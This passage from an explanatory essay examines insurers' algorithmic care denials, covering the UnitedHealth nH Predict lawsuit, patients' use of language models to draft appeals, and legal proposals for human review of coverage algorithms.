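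UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and told Healthcare Dive that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. No court has settled the point, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes it as an argument for later in the case. The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the families' account, but the company could have tightened its rules at the same time for other reasons.

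The surviving part of the lawsuit comes close to claiming a contractual right to a human decision. Federal law displaced several of the families' claims, but a judge let them argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on what it designed nH Predict to do, whether it meant the program to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. The company did not have to disclose the program's source code or data. This fits the claim, which depends less on how the program calculates than on whether doctors felt free to disagree with it. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a date of about 6 December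 2027 for the case to be ready for trial.

### Appeals that a machine writes

Patients have begun to use language models to appeal insurance denials. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) writes in *Time* that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to fight back. Unell (2026) gives an example in a newsletter, *AI Denials & AI Appeals*. If an insurer refuses an MRI scan because the patient has not had an X-ray first, and a California regulator has already overturned that requirement for someone else, a model can find the regulator's reasoning and reuse it in the patient's letter.

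This removes several of the obstacles people described to the Commonwealth Fund. Patients can use a model to learn that they have a right to appeal, where to send the letter and what to put in it. Reyes could dictate her letter during a week when she cannot hold a pen. If many more people appealed, insurers would make less money by denying small claims and waiting to see who objects. The success rate would also become more informative, because the unknown part of the formula shrinks as *a* approaches 1.

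More appeals also mean less time for each one. If an insurer's doctors can spend an hour on each of 115 appeals, the same doctors would have about 14 minutes for each of 500. The insurer could hire more doctors or have a language model read the appeals. If it used a language model, one program would refuse the claim, another would write the appeal and a third would reject the appeal before any person had considered the case.

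Review by a model might still be better than a signature after 1.2 seconds. A model would at least read the letter, and might detect that a missing document had now arrived. But the patient's model and the insurer's would adapt to each other, and a claim could succeed because of its wording rather than the illness. Models also sometimes invent medical studies, which a hurried reviewer might believe. An insurer could reduce these risks by letting software grant appeals but never reject them, similar to the rule some states already have for first decisions, and by having doctors recheck a random sample of grants and rejections. Patients who did not use a model would still fare worse, and they may be the ones who most need help.

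### Before, after and above the loop

In his 2026 paper *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl considers the reasons given for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from more accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. He concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He would foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, rather than concentrate on protecting human decisions.

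An earlier proposal for workplaces, published by him and several colleagues in 2023, illustrates what this could mean. Before the loop, employers would consult workers before introducing a system. After the loop, a person could have a decision explained and reviewed. Above the loop, somebody would keep assessing the effects of the whole system. In Reyes's case, disabled claimants could have told the form's designers about conditions that come and go, and auditors could have re-examined a sample of refusals.

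*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews a plan by Jennifer Oliva, another legal scholar, for human involvement above the loop in health insurance. State offices staffed with data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would test coverage algorithms before companies could sell them and monitor them afterwards, roughly as regulators treat risky medical devices. Because the duties would fall on the software's makers, the plan might avoid the federal law that stops states from regulating many employers' health plans. Oliva accepts that courts could still read that law broadly enough to block her plan.

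Much of the evidence supports Adam-Prassl. A doctor's electronic signature on a batch of 50 denials improves neither accuracy nor dignity, and the experiments suggest that even conscientious people miss many of a machine's errors. But one can reply that institutions have rarely tested review under fair conditions. Cigna's doctors, on the reported figures, had no time. The Arkansas nurse who visited Tammy Dobbs had no power to restore her hours, and the Dutch officials who checked benefit applications did not know why the program had picked them. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case had the full record, the authority to reverse the denial and no employer with an interest in the outcome, and van Terheyden got his money.

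This reply is stronger for review after a decision than for a human in the loop. The doctors in Pakistan had training, a complete description of each case and the freedom to ignore the advice, and wrong advice still misled them. A reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage they lacked, because a patient has already said that something is wrong and often what it is. Adam-Prassl would also keep people involved at that stage, so the disagreement is largely about whether the law could rely on review as much as it now does if review were better funded. Van Terheyden, himself a doctor, needed two appeals and seven months to recover $350.
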